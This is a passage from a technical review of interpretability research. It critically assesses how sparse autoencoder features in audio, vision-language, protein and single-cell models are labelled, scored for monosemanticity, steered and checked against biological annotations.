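Singh and colleagues then steered one feature at a time while the larger model generated music from the prompt "Simple melody". They used CLAP, a model that compares sounds and text, to check whether steering made the music more similar to the clips that activated the feature most strongly. Similarity increased for 268 of 1,071 features (25%). If steering changed similarity at random, it would increase for about half of the features, so steering most features seems to have made the music less similar to their clips.

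The listening test is better evidence. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips and chose which of three versions best matched an example of the feature. They chose the steered version 66 times out of 100, the original 17 times, and a version steered in a random direction of the same size 17 times. Singh and colleagues drew the sets from the 50 features that had responded best, so the test shows that some musical concepts respond to a single feature but doesn't show how many do.

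### Why automatic captions miss speech sounds

Researchers need an automatic method to label thousands of features, as they do for images. Aparin and colleagues cut out the positions where a feature was active, joined them into two-second clips, and had an audio captioning model describe each clip. A language model then combined the descriptions into one label. This worked for features that responded to sounds such as ringing alarms and birdsong, but a feature that responded to the sound "ba" was labeled "a man is speaking".

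There are at least three reasons for this. First, the captioning model was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds, so it had little training in describing speech sounds. Second, the clips were unnatural. A two-second clip can contain up to 100 fragments of 20 milliseconds each from different speakers, which the model may describe as a conversation. Third, the test recordings were mostly speech and the threshold for counting a feature as active was low, so weak activity during speech could push the label of almost any feature towards "speech".

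Longer clips help with music, where a style or instrument lasts for seconds. Singh and colleagues labeled features by giving Google's Gemini Flash 1.5 the ten clips on which each feature was strongest, and also by using Essentia, a set of music classifiers with fixed categories. Eighty people chose the best label for sets of clips and rated their confidence, which averaged 3.96 out of 5 for Essentia's labels and 3.19 for Gemini's. Gemini can describe sounds outside a fixed list of categories, but its labels were apparently less convincing.

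Speech features can be labelled without captions, using transcripts aligned with the audio. Aparin and colleagues assigned a speech sound to a feature if that sound was present in more than half of the positions where the feature fired. They counted a position as correct if at least one active feature had the right label, which gave 92% for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT. This rule is generous because, with five active labelled features that are each right half the time independently of the others, at least one will be right 97% of the time. Choosing one label per position, for instance by a vote weighted by feature strength, would be a stricter test.

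## What it means for a unit to have one meaning, and how this is measured in images

Researchers call a neuron or a feature monosemantic if it has one meaning. The labels for speech features showed that a description can fit some of a feature's activity and miss the rest, so the verdict depends on which responses researchers examine. The word covers at least three claims:

- the inputs on which the unit fires most strongly look alike;
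- a short description predicts how strongly the unit fires;
- the unit fires on one concept and on nothing else.

Images suit a comparison of the three, because a person can judge a page of pictures at a glance.

### A bird feature with mixed weak responses

Suppose a collection of 50,000 photographs contains 20 pictures of birds. A feature fires with strength 10 on all 20, and with strength 1 on 380 others that show cars, kitchens, trees and other things. Someone who looks at the 16 pictures on which the feature fires most strongly sees only birds, so the first claim seems to hold.

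The second claim is also true. Over the whole collection, the correlation between "contains a bird" and the feature's strength is 0.92, because a correlation gives most weight to the strong responses. The third claim is false, because 95% of the pictures on which the feature fires contain no bird, and these pictures account for about two thirds of its total activity.

A feature can respond weakly to other concepts without having a second meaning. In superposition, directions overlap, so even a feature that matches the model's "bird" direction exactly would pick up some interference from other concepts. The third claim therefore needs a cutoff below which responses count as noise. With a cutoff of 2, this feature fires only on birds.

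### The Monosemanticity Score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure how alike a unit's images are. They run a large set of images through the model and rescale the unit's strengths so that the weakest becomes 0 and the strongest becomes 1. A second image model, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how alike the images are. The Monosemanticity Score is

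MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where aₙ is the unit's rescaled strength on image n, sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, and both sums run over all pairs of different images. The score is an average similarity in which a pair counts for more if the unit fires strongly on both images.

The score includes weak responses, so it can show that the bird feature also responds to other things. If two bird pictures have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have a similarity of zero, the score would be 0.8 for the birds alone, but including the 380 weak responses lowers it to 0.09.

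Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the class token of CLIP ViT-L/14, with about 20 features active per image. In the last layer, even the best neuron scored only about 0.01. The best feature of a Matryoshka SAE scored 0.82 when the SAE was as wide as the layer, and 1.00 when it was 64 times as wide. The best feature is a poor guide to the rest, and a score of 1.00 may only mean that a feature fires on two nearly identical photographs. The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also gives averages, using two different models to judge similarity:

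| Units in CLIP's last layer | Average score, DINOv2 as judge | Average score, a smaller CLIP as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| SAE, same width as the layer | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| SAE, 4 times as wide | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| SAE, 64 times as wide | 0.13 | 0.54 |

SAE features score higher with either model used to compute the similarities, but the scale of the scores depends heavily on the model, so a score means little unless the model is named.

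The comparison with neurons is also less informative than it looks, because almost any neuron will score close to the average similarity of all images, whatever its strongest images show. A neuron's activations spread over positive and negative values, so after rescaling, an ordinary image may have a strength near 0.5. The 16 strongest images form only 120 of the more than one billion pairs in a set of 50,000 images. The published numbers fit this explanation, since the scores of neurons in the last layer average 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002.

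An SAE feature is exactly zero on most images, so pairs that include those images drop out of the average. Some of the SAE's gain over the original neurons at equal width must come from these zeros alone, though Pach and colleagues take the gain as evidence that sparse reconstruction separates concepts. A fairer baseline would keep only the 20 strongest original neurons for each image and set the others to zero before computing the score.

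### What people saw, and what the score rewards

To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and asked which set of images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. The study had 1,000 questions, 71 participants and three answers per question. The majority answer matched the score 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 56.6% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

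The questions covered small and large differences in score about equally. Two features picked at random would usually have fairly similar scores, so people would agree with the score less often than they did in the study. The participants also never saw the images that produced weaker responses, so they would have found the bird feature perfectly focused, even though its score of 0.09 is near the bottom. The study supports the score as a measure of whether the strongest images look alike, but it does not test the third claim.

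A feature can also score low because its concept is broad. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species, with nested dictionaries sized to match the levels of the tree of life. The first three features, which are trained to describe every picture as well as possible, had an average score of 0.06. The last and largest group averaged 0.24. A feature that fired on all plants and nothing else would have one meaning to a botanist, but its score would be low because plants as different as moss and oak trees don't look alike.

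Sparsity also has a large effect. Reducing the number of active features per image from 50 to one raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.37, but lowered the variance the SAE explained from 75% to 31%. An SAE with one active feature per image sorts images into groups, much like a clustering method, and loses what images in different groups have in common.

### Steering a language model through its image encoder

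LLaVA is a language model that receives CLIP's patch activations as part of its input. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between the two and fixed one feature at a chosen value on every patch. When they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem, raising a "pencil" feature turned the poem into one about pencils.

They tested 100 features in this way, with GPT-4.1-mini judging the answers, and compared them with mean-difference vectors.

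| Outcome | SAE feature | Mean-difference vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer still follows the request | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppressed concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Unrelated images still described correctly | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The suppression results are stronger evidence than the insertion results. In suppression, SAE features and mean-difference vectors removed the concept equally often, but the SAE features did much less damage to other descriptions. In insertion, the mean-difference vectors produced the concept slightly more often and disrupted the answer more, which may only mean that they were applied more strongly. The table combines all 100 features, so it doesn't show whether features with higher Monosemanticity Scores steer better.

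A feature's effect on the output can also differ from what activates it. Pach and colleagues describe a feature for golden retrievers that could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. They suggest that the SAE may separate breeds that the language model does not. Some other features had no clear effect on the output.

### Testing a description by editing activations

Stevens and colleagues tested specific descriptions of features by editing those features. In a picture of a blue jay, they selected the wing and found a CLIP feature that activates most strongly on images of blue feathers. When they weakened this feature, a classifier trained on CLIP's activations changed its answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. They also suppressed a "sand" feature of DINOv2 at every patch of another picture. A classifier that labels the parts of a scene then labelled the sand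 as ground or water, while its labels for the rest of the picture hardly changed.

These edits show that the features affect the output in a sensible way, but other descriptions of the features could also fit the results. A feature that meant "blue jay" rather than "blue feathers" could also produce the first result, because weakening it would lead the classifier to choose the next most similar bird. Weakening the same feature in pictures of other blue birds would distinguish between the two descriptions. Stevens and colleagues also chose their examples by hand with an interactive tool, so the examples don't show how often such a test succeeds.

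Their comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 comes closer to testing whether a feature responds to only one concept. One CLIP feature fires on the skyline of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach. It did not fire when tested on images of Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag. Such closely related images are a harder test than random ones, most of which have nothing to do with South America.

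In DINOv2, the closest feature found also activated on the pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly were of lamps. Someone who tested the two features only on pictures of Brazil would have given them the same label.

Another CLIP feature fires on car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. Stevens and colleagues found no single DINOv2 feature that covers them all, and suggest that CLIP learned to group them from captions. This shows a weakness of the Monosemanticity Score, which uses another model to measure how similar images are. If that model is DINOv2 and it doesn't group photographs and cartoons of crashes, this feature will probably get a low score, even though people see "crash" as one concept.

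### Predicting activity from a description

For text, researchers often measure the second claim with an autointerpretability score. One language model writes a description of a unit, and another uses the description to predict how strongly the unit fires on new text. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this method to images. Their procedure has five steps:

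1. Train an SAE on patch activations and average each feature's strength within each cell of a 4 × 4 grid over the image.
2. Have LLaVA caption every cell separately, describing its textures, shapes and colours.
3. Take the ten images on which a feature is strongest. Give the captions and strengths from five of them to the language model Gemma and ask for the common concept in one sentence.
4. Give Gemma this sentence and the captions from the other five images, mixed with five random ones, and ask it to predict the strength in each of the 160 cells on a scale from 0 to 10.
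5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

A description can score well even if the feature also responds to other things. Gemma described one feature as responding mainly to green vegetation, and the description scored a high 0.76. But in the captions Gemma used to write the description, a cloudy blue sky had a strength of 6, the same as a curled green leaf. The feature therefore seems to respond to more than vegetation, unless attention had carried information about nearby plants into the sky patches.

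As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions. The average score of one SAE fell from about 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe.

They also ran a user study with two features, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw the images themselves, with the feature's strength in each cell marked on a three-point scale. They described the concept and then predicted the strengths in new images. The 16 people who remained after exclusions scored an average of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma.

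Gemma's score on an image correlated with the participants' score on the same image at r = 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This result uses only 14 images because the feature did not fire in the other six, which leaves a correlation undefined for them. The interval is wide, and its calculation assumes that the 14 images are independent, although they belong to only two features.

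The study shows that images that are hard for Gemma also tend to be hard for people. Researchers want to use the score to tell interpretable features from uninterpretable ones, but the study's main limitation is that both of its features were interpretable. Testing this use would take dozens of features with high and low scores, rather than a larger sample of images.

### Good reconstruction and low scores

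Chiaburu and colleagues then scored SAEs for three image models (DINOv2, a supervised vision transformer and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP) on three photo collections. Every SAE had 12,288 features. They compared ReLU and TopK SAEs with a matching-pursuit SAE, which picks the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on the remainder for up to 100 rounds. The ranges below cover all nine combinations of model and collection.

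| SAE design | Features active per patch | Variance explained | Average autointerpretability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | about 6,100 (50%) | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 (20%) | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 (0.8%) | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

They conclude that good reconstruction does not guarantee interpretable features. That is surely right, but these SAEs are a weak test of it. Each activation contains only 384 or 768 numbers, so rebuilding it from thousands of active features is easy. Two of the three designs were hardly sparse, and a feature that fires on half of all patches can't be expected to have one meaning. The only design with a small share of active features had the highest scores on average.

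The ReLU SAEs probably have so many active features because their encoders include batch normalisation, which tends to centre each feature's input near zero. About half of the inputs are then positive, and the L1 penalty was too weak to change this.

Their dictionaries also look almost untrained. Chiaburu and colleagues report the highest cosine similarity between any two feature directions in each SAE. It is 0.3146 for the ReLU SAEs on DINOv2 across all three collections, and 0.2111 for all six ReLU SAEs on the other two models. These values would be unlikely to match to four decimal places if the directions had adapted to different data. Random directions would give about 0.29 and 0.21, so either training barely moved these directions or the measurement used their starting values.

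Captioning also loses information. LLaVA describes a cell about 56 pixels wide in a few sentences, and many of the descriptions are generic. Chiaburu and colleagues scored only the 200 features with the highest average strength, which probably favours broad ones. They acknowledge that the captions or Gemma, and not only the feature, can cause a low score.

### Two scores that did not correlate

Chiaburu and colleagues also computed the Monosemanticity Score and found that it did not correlate with the autointerpretability score. They conclude that no single measure of this kind is enough to verify that features are interpretable.

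However, their Monosemanticity Scores come from the formula in the preprint by Pach and colleagues, which divides by the number of image pairs. The published version reports the same scores for CLIP but divides by the sum of the weights. The difference is large for sparse features. If a feature fires at full strength on 100 of 10,000 images, and any two of those 100 have a similarity of 0.8, the published formula gives 0.8. The preprint's formula gives 0.00008, because it also counts the pairs in which the feature is inactive on one or both images. A feature that fired at full strength on every image would score 0.1 under either formula if the average similarity between images were 0.1.

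So under the preprint's formula, features score high mostly by firing often. This would explain why Chiaburu and colleagues found very low scores, from 0.0004 to 0.106, and why the matching-pursuit SAEs came last in every combination. It may also explain why DINOv2's raw neurons scored slightly higher than SAE features on bird photographs (0.060 against 0.050), the reverse of what Pach and colleagues found in CLIP. On the autointerpretability score, however, the SAE features scored higher (0.35 against 0.28).

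The correlation also uses each of the 27 SAEs' average scores on the two measures, and the two averages cover different features, so it can't show whether a feature that scores well on one measure scores well on the other. The broader conclusion may still be right, since the bird feature and the crash feature show how the two scores could disagree. A proper test would recompute the Monosemanticity Score with the published formula and compare the two scores feature by feature.

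### Text, images and proteins

Chiaburu and colleagues compare their result with a figure for text from a 2023 study by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, and with figures for proteins from a 2025 study by Gujral and colleagues.

| Data | Model under study | Models that describe and predict | Features scored | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Pythia-70M | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 150 | about 0.15 |
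| Images | DINOv2 | Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | 100 | about 0.35 |
| Whole proteins | ESM-2 | Claude 3.5 | 200 | about 0.66 |
| Amino acids | ESM-2 | Claude 3.5 | 200 | about 0.63 |

Other choices change the score by as much as the kind of data does, so the table doesn't show that protein features are the easiest to interpret and text features the hardest. For the same image SAE, the score ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on which Gemma model was used, and across image SAEs it ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The image score in the table also comes from a ReLU SAE in which half of the features were active.

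The mix of inputs affects the correlation just as much. Suppose a language model can predict whether a feature is active somewhere in an image, but not in which cells. On images where the feature fires, the true strengths average 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5. The predictions have the same average and spread but are unrelated to the true values, so the correlation is zero. Now add an equal number of cells from random images in which both the true and the predicted strengths are zero. The correlation rises to 0.67, although the model's predictions are no better.

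A fair comparison across kinds of data would use the same SAE design, sparsity, language model and mix of strong and random inputs for each. It would also need baselines for each kind, such as shuffled descriptions and raw neurons, because some inputs are easier to describe in words than others.

### Training towards a score

Researchers can tune an SAE to raise such a score. *Beyond the Hard Budget* does this with TopK SAEs on whole-image vectors. A TopK SAE always uses k features, so some of them may barely match the image. Its loss also doesn't penalize features that fall just outside the top k. The study adds an L1 penalty on these features, but only on those that make the top k for at least one other image in the batch. Without this limit, many more features stopped activating.

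The researchers chose the strength of the penalty that gave the highest Monosemanticity Score on held-out images without making reconstruction worse. As a second check, they measured class purity, the share of a feature's activity that falls on the ImageNet class that sets it off most often. These are the results on ImageNet with k = 32:

| Model | Monosemanticity Score, plain TopK | With penalty | Class purity, plain TopK | With penalty |
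| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.290 | 0.357 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.358 | 0.382 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.417 | 0.553 |

The penalty barely changed the share of variance explained. A rise in the Monosemanticity Score is unsurprising when researchers select for it, and here similarity was measured with the same model that the SAE decomposed. The rise in class purity is better evidence because purity is based on human labels instead of a model's similarity scores.

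The study also shows images from the top, middle and bottom of a feature's response range, which directly addresses the problem with the bird feature. In the examples from the plain SAE, the images with the strongest responses share a concept but those with the weakest are mixed, while in the examples from the SAE with the penalty, even the images with the weakest responses share the concept. The examples cover only a few features, but researchers could easily make the same display for any image SAE.

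Both measures give higher scores to narrow concepts. A feature for dogs in general would have low class purity, because ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds, and the images that activate it would look less alike than images of a single breed. An SAE with a feature for every breed but none for "dog" would score higher on average than one that also had the general feature. Researchers could test whether tuning with the penalty removes general features by measuring how well the best single feature identifies broad categories such as "dog" or "vehicle" before and after adding it.

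## Checking features against known biology: proteins and cells

For image features, people or other models had to judge what a set of pictures had in common, but researchers can check protein features against records that don't depend on the SAE. Nobody can read a string of amino acids like a sentence, but biologists have spent decades recording what the parts of proteins do. Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProt, marks which amino acids bind a metal, form a bond or belong to a known domain (a stretch of the chain that folds and works as a unit).

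### From activity to a match

A feature's strength is a number and an annotation is a yes or no, so matching them requires a cutoff. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, divided each feature's strengths by the largest value they found in 50,000 proteins and tried five cutoffs from 0 to 0.8. At each cutoff, precision is the share of the feature's firings that fall on annotated amino acids. Recall is normally the share of annotated amino acids on which the feature fires, and F1 combines the two:

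F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall counted per amino acid is low when a feature is more specific than the annotation. For example, one feature fires on two conserved positions in each of 45 tyrosine recombinases (enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA) and nowhere else. The annotated domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall is 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere in it, which raises both scores to 1.

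Suppose that a set of proteins contains 100 zinc fingers, each 25 amino acids long, and that a feature behaves as follows:

| Cutoff | Firings | Firings inside a zinc finger | Zinc fingers hit | Precision | Recall by domain | F1 by domain | F1 by amino acid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 1,000 | 300 | 95 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 160 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
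| 0.8 | 50 | 48 | 30 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.04 |

Simon and Zou would keep the cutoff of 0.5 and the score of 0.80. They count anything above 0.5 as a match, the same threshold Migliorini and colleagues used for Boltz-2.

Recall by domain favors features that fire often, because they are likely to fire at least once in a long domain. A feature that fires at random on 1% of amino acids will hit a domain of 300 amino acids 95% of the time. Even with perfect recall, though, F1 exceeds 0.5 only when precision exceeds one third, so a random feature can match only annotations that cover more than a third of all amino acids.

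### Chance matches

Simon and Zou searched for matches between features and annotations in 25,000 proteins and counted only those that also had an F1 score above 0.5 in another 25,000. They compared 10,240 features per layer with 433 annotations at five cutoffs, which gives about 22 million scores for each layer. If the features were meaningless and each score had a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing by luck, about 220 would pass in the first set. Each of those would have the same chance of passing in the second set, so almost certainly none would pass in both.

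A held-out set also gives a less inflated estimate of how strong a match is, because the best of many scores is usually partly due to luck. Goodfire's *ESM-C layer 60 manifolds*, an interactive page about a dictionary for a larger protein model, gives an example. Among the amino acids on which one dictionary entry is active, an annotation called DUF1214 was 44 times as common in one cluster as in the others, but only 16 times as common in proteins that were not used to find the clusters.

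The split doesn't stop a feature that recognises only one protein family from matching that family's annotations in both halves. Proteins with a common ancestor have similar sequences and usually the same annotations, and Simon and Zou describe no step to keep relatives on the same side. If researchers kept each family on one side, only a feature that recognises zinc binding across families would pass as a zinc-binding feature.

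### Features and neurons in ESM-2

ESM-2 learned by filling in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Simon and Zou studied its smallest version, which has six layers and represents each amino acid with 320 numbers. For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs with an L1 penalty and kept the one whose features best matched the annotations. They report up to 2,548 matching features per layer, compared with at most 46 matching neurons. The features covered up to 143 different annotations, while the neurons covered up to 15.

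The figure of 2,548 may count pairs of features and annotations rather than features. If it counted features, it would be 25% of the dictionary, but Simon and Zou also say that Swiss-Prot labels fewer than 20% of features. Their methods section describes counting pairs, so a feature that matched two overlapping annotations would count twice.

Even taken at face value, the counts for features and neurons differ mostly because the dictionary is 32 times as large as the layer. The 46 matching neurons are 14% of the 320 in a layer, so a feature is less than twice as likely as a neuron to match a concept. Simon and Zou also rescaled each neuron so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1, so a neuron that signals a concept with strongly negative values could not match it.

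They consider the gap strong evidence of superposition. But 320 dimensions are enough to give each of the 143 annotations a direction perpendicular to all the others. As with GraphCast's cyclone feature, poor matches for single neurons don't establish superposition.

The matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs on the result, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds matched individual amino acid types.

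A feature's match is the closest annotation on the list, which may not describe what the feature responds to. Three features matched the annotation for the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, proteins whose chain forms a barrel. One fires almost only on these receptors and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, also fire on beta barrels in many other proteins.

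### Gaps in the databases

Some of a feature's apparent errors come from missing annotations. One ESM-2 feature fires on a single conserved amino acid in a short pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins on which it fired strongly had the Nudix annotation, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. A second feature fired on a protein that had no Swiss-Prot label for a peptidase domain, although other databases did label the domain.

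Gaps like these make precision look too low. If 30 of the 40 firings outside the known zinc fingers in the earlier example were on real but unannotated zinc fingers, the feature's true precision would be 0.95 instead of 0.80. In both cases above, other databases already had the missing annotations. For a third feature, Simon and Zou suggest binding sites that Swiss-Prot doesn't list, and note that these still need validation. They give only selected examples, so we don't know how often an apparent error is a gap.

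The gaps in curated annotations may be large. The Eukaryotic Linear Motif database contained only about 350 curated motifs in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. Researchers can also use labels that they calculate. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) compares ESM-2 features with the local geometry of the folded chain, which in principle has a value at every amino acid of a protein with a known structure.

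### Steering a repeat

Simon and Zou also tested whether features affect ESM-2's predictions. In collagen, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features fire on glycines in this pattern. The researchers took a short sequence with a glycine and, three positions later, a hidden amino acid. They strengthened one of these features only at the glycine and added back the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. ESM-2 then gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. In longer sequences, the effect continued over several repeats but weakened with each one.

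For comparison, strengthening the three features that best matched glycine in general (F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.995) changed the prediction only at the edited position. So the first three features seem to represent the repeat and not just the amino acid. Collagen is an easy case because the expected result is a single amino acid at a known position. It is much harder to say which amino acids a model should predict if a "binding site" feature becomes stronger.

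### Families and functions

Other studies also found that many features detect protein families. MIT News reports that the features found in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) were most likely to encode a protein's family and certain functions, including metabolic and biosynthetic processes. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that protein language models combine generic features with family-specific ones. *RumiFold* (2026), which presents a protein-folding language model, reports that most of the model's labelled features detect a family or domain and fire on only a few amino acids in each member.

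A feature that detects a protein family can look like one that detects a function, because related proteins usually have the same function. Only the function feature should fire on an unrelated protein that evolved the same function independently. Matching features against Swiss-Prot annotations won't reveal the difference if nearly all the annotated examples come from one family.

Features can also help explain predictions. Adams and colleagues trained linear probes on SAE features to predict properties such as heat stability and a protein's location in the cell. They used the probes to identify known sequence determinants of these properties. They treat predictive features with no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

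Even if SAE features predict better than the plain activations, that would not show what the features mean. An SAE can't add information to an activation, but it turns 320 numbers into 10,240 through a nonlinear step, so a linear probe on the features can draw boundaries that a linear probe on the activation can't. Random features of the same number and sparsity would have some of the same advantage, so they are a better baseline than the plain activations alone.

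Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without annotations or a probe by replacing a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking whether the model still works. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied this test to the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, which supplies activations to the structure predictor ESMFold. Matryoshka SAEs preserved both language modelling and structure prediction at least as well as SAEs with TopK or an L1 penalty.

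### A description for every ESMC feature

In 2026 the research organisation Biohub released SAEs for ESMC, a family of protein language models with up to 6 billion parameters. The SAE it has studied most has 16,384 features for layer 60 of the largest model, with 64 active at each amino acid. A group of AI agents described every feature by mapping it onto known biology in protein databases, so the descriptions are not independent discoveries. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* gives no figure for their accuracy.

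*RumiFold* suggests how many features would pass a stricter test. It trained a dictionary of the same size on ESM-C activations and compared the features with 562 annotations of amino acids and 8,714 of whole proteins. Of the live features, 21.3% passed. On RumiFold's own activations, 13.7% of a trained dictionary's features passed, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary, so a small share of labels can come from luck or from the data. The features without a match could represent something that no database records, a mixture, or nothing in particular, and a system that has to describe every feature will produce a confident sentence in all three cases.

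Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write descriptions of 1,200 ESM-2 features and test them with an autointerpretability score like the one for image features. The median score was 0.72. However, Claude predicted only how strongly a feature fired at its peak in each protein, and it had access to the protein's Swiss-Prot record, including its text. It could therefore do well by recognising the protein's family, without identifying where in the protein the feature fires.

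A feature's description also depends on the size of the dictionary. Biohub notes that a small dictionary might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one has separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulfur clusters and calcium-binding loops. One entry can also contain several groups of amino acids. In Goodfire's dictionary for the same layer, most of the 24 entries on display each form a dense cloud of amino acids with a few arms. The common annotations differ between arms, so a one-sentence description could easily cover one arm and miss the rest.

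The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, linked one of its SAE features to prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA* tested this feature on new genomes. It fired cleanly on the prophages in some, but in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. As a prophage detector it scored 0.636, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.680 for a neural network classifier built on Evo 2. That is a good result for a single feature found without labeled data, but "prophage" only partly describes what it detects.

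### Predicting enzymes from ESMC features

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, used Biohub's dictionary to predict which reactions enzymes catalyse. They trained a linear classifier on 3,894 microbial enzymes and tested it on 974 others, with 161 possible subclasses. They compared it with a classifier that uses runs of three amino acids, and with BLASTp, which searches for the most similar known protein and copies its label.

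| Method | Top answer correct | Correct answer in top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs of three amino acids | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| SAE, which features are active | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| SAE, feature strengths | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| SAE, both | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp's main weakness is that it found no similar protein for 123 of the 974 enzymes. When it did find one, it was right 92% of the time. For the other 123, the SAE classifier that used only which features were active included the right answer in its top five 62% of the time. Using BLASTp where possible and that classifier for the rest would put the right answer in the top five for about 90.5% of enzymes, the same as the best SAE version alone. The features are therefore most useful for proteins without known relatives.

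In a harder test, Hu and colleagues left a whole subclass out of training and had the classifier predict the broader class of its enzymes. It was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for a classifier that used runs of three amino acids. Hu and colleagues compare the 47.7% with 14.3% for a random guess among seven classes, but always answering "hydrolase", the largest class, would be right for about 23% of the enzymes in their data.

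Neither test shows that the SAE helped, because Hu and colleagues did not train the same classifier on the plain activations of ESMC.

The classifier made its predictions from numbers alone, and Hu and colleagues used the feature descriptions afterwards to explain the results. For example, the description of the most informative feature for hydrolases mentions the catalytic triad, three amino acids that catalyze the reaction in many of these enzymes. But the agents wrote the descriptions using databases that record what enzymes do, so some agreement with known biology is unsurprising. The feature by itself also accounts for less than 5% of the uncertainty about whether an enzyme in the benchmark is a hydrolase (its mutual information with the class is 0.025).

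Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of uncharacterised proteins that may be enzymes. They found these by searching for keywords in the names of known domains, without using the SAE features.

The descriptions are a useful index, since a biologist can search 16,384 of them for "zinc" and get a short list of features to examine. But a description needs a test like *LAMBDA*'s, on proteins the agents did not see and with precision measured for each amino acid, before anyone uses it as evidence about what ESMC represents.

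### Training on the annotations

Researchers can also assign the labels before training. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, reserve some features of a TopK SAE for chosen concepts, such as a molecular function or a type of binding site, and leave the rest free. The loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁A + λ₂O

Here A is the error of a linear classifier that predicts each concept from the activation, using database annotations as the correct answers. The detector for each reserved feature points in the same direction as this classifier's weights, and the reconstruction term can only rescale the detector. O is a penalty for breaking known relations between concepts, such as one function being a special case of another. Liu and colleagues noticed that reconstruction tended to rely on the free features, so they raise a concept's reserved feature to at least the average strength of the free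 ones whenever the classifier puts that concept's probability above 50%.

A reserved feature is in effect a linear probe inside a dictionary. If it matches its concept on new proteins, the concept is linearly decodable, which an ordinary probe would also have shown. The match isn't evidence that the protein model separates the concept on its own, just as the GOHR agent's action features were weak evidence because the loss was designed to produce them. Liu and colleagues report that their features match concepts more closely than those of ordinary SAEs, but the loss trains them to do so. Only the free features could count as discoveries. This matters less for steering, because a researcher who wants to promote a known function only needs a direction that works.

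Labels can also influence features indirectly. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* used an ordinary SAE, trained without the melting temperatures of the nanobodies (small antibodies). But the underlying model had already been fine-tuned on those temperatures, so the features were not independent of them.

### Genes in single cells

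Sequencing the RNA in a single cell shows how active each of its genes is. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, each trained on this data from roughly 30 million cells. Each position in their input represents a gene. Geneformer receives a cell's genes ranked by activity, while scGPT receives the genes along with their measured values.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a TopK SAE on every layer of both models, with 32 features active at each position.

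| | Geneformer | scGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Dimensions per layer | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Variance explained | 77–85% | 86–94% |
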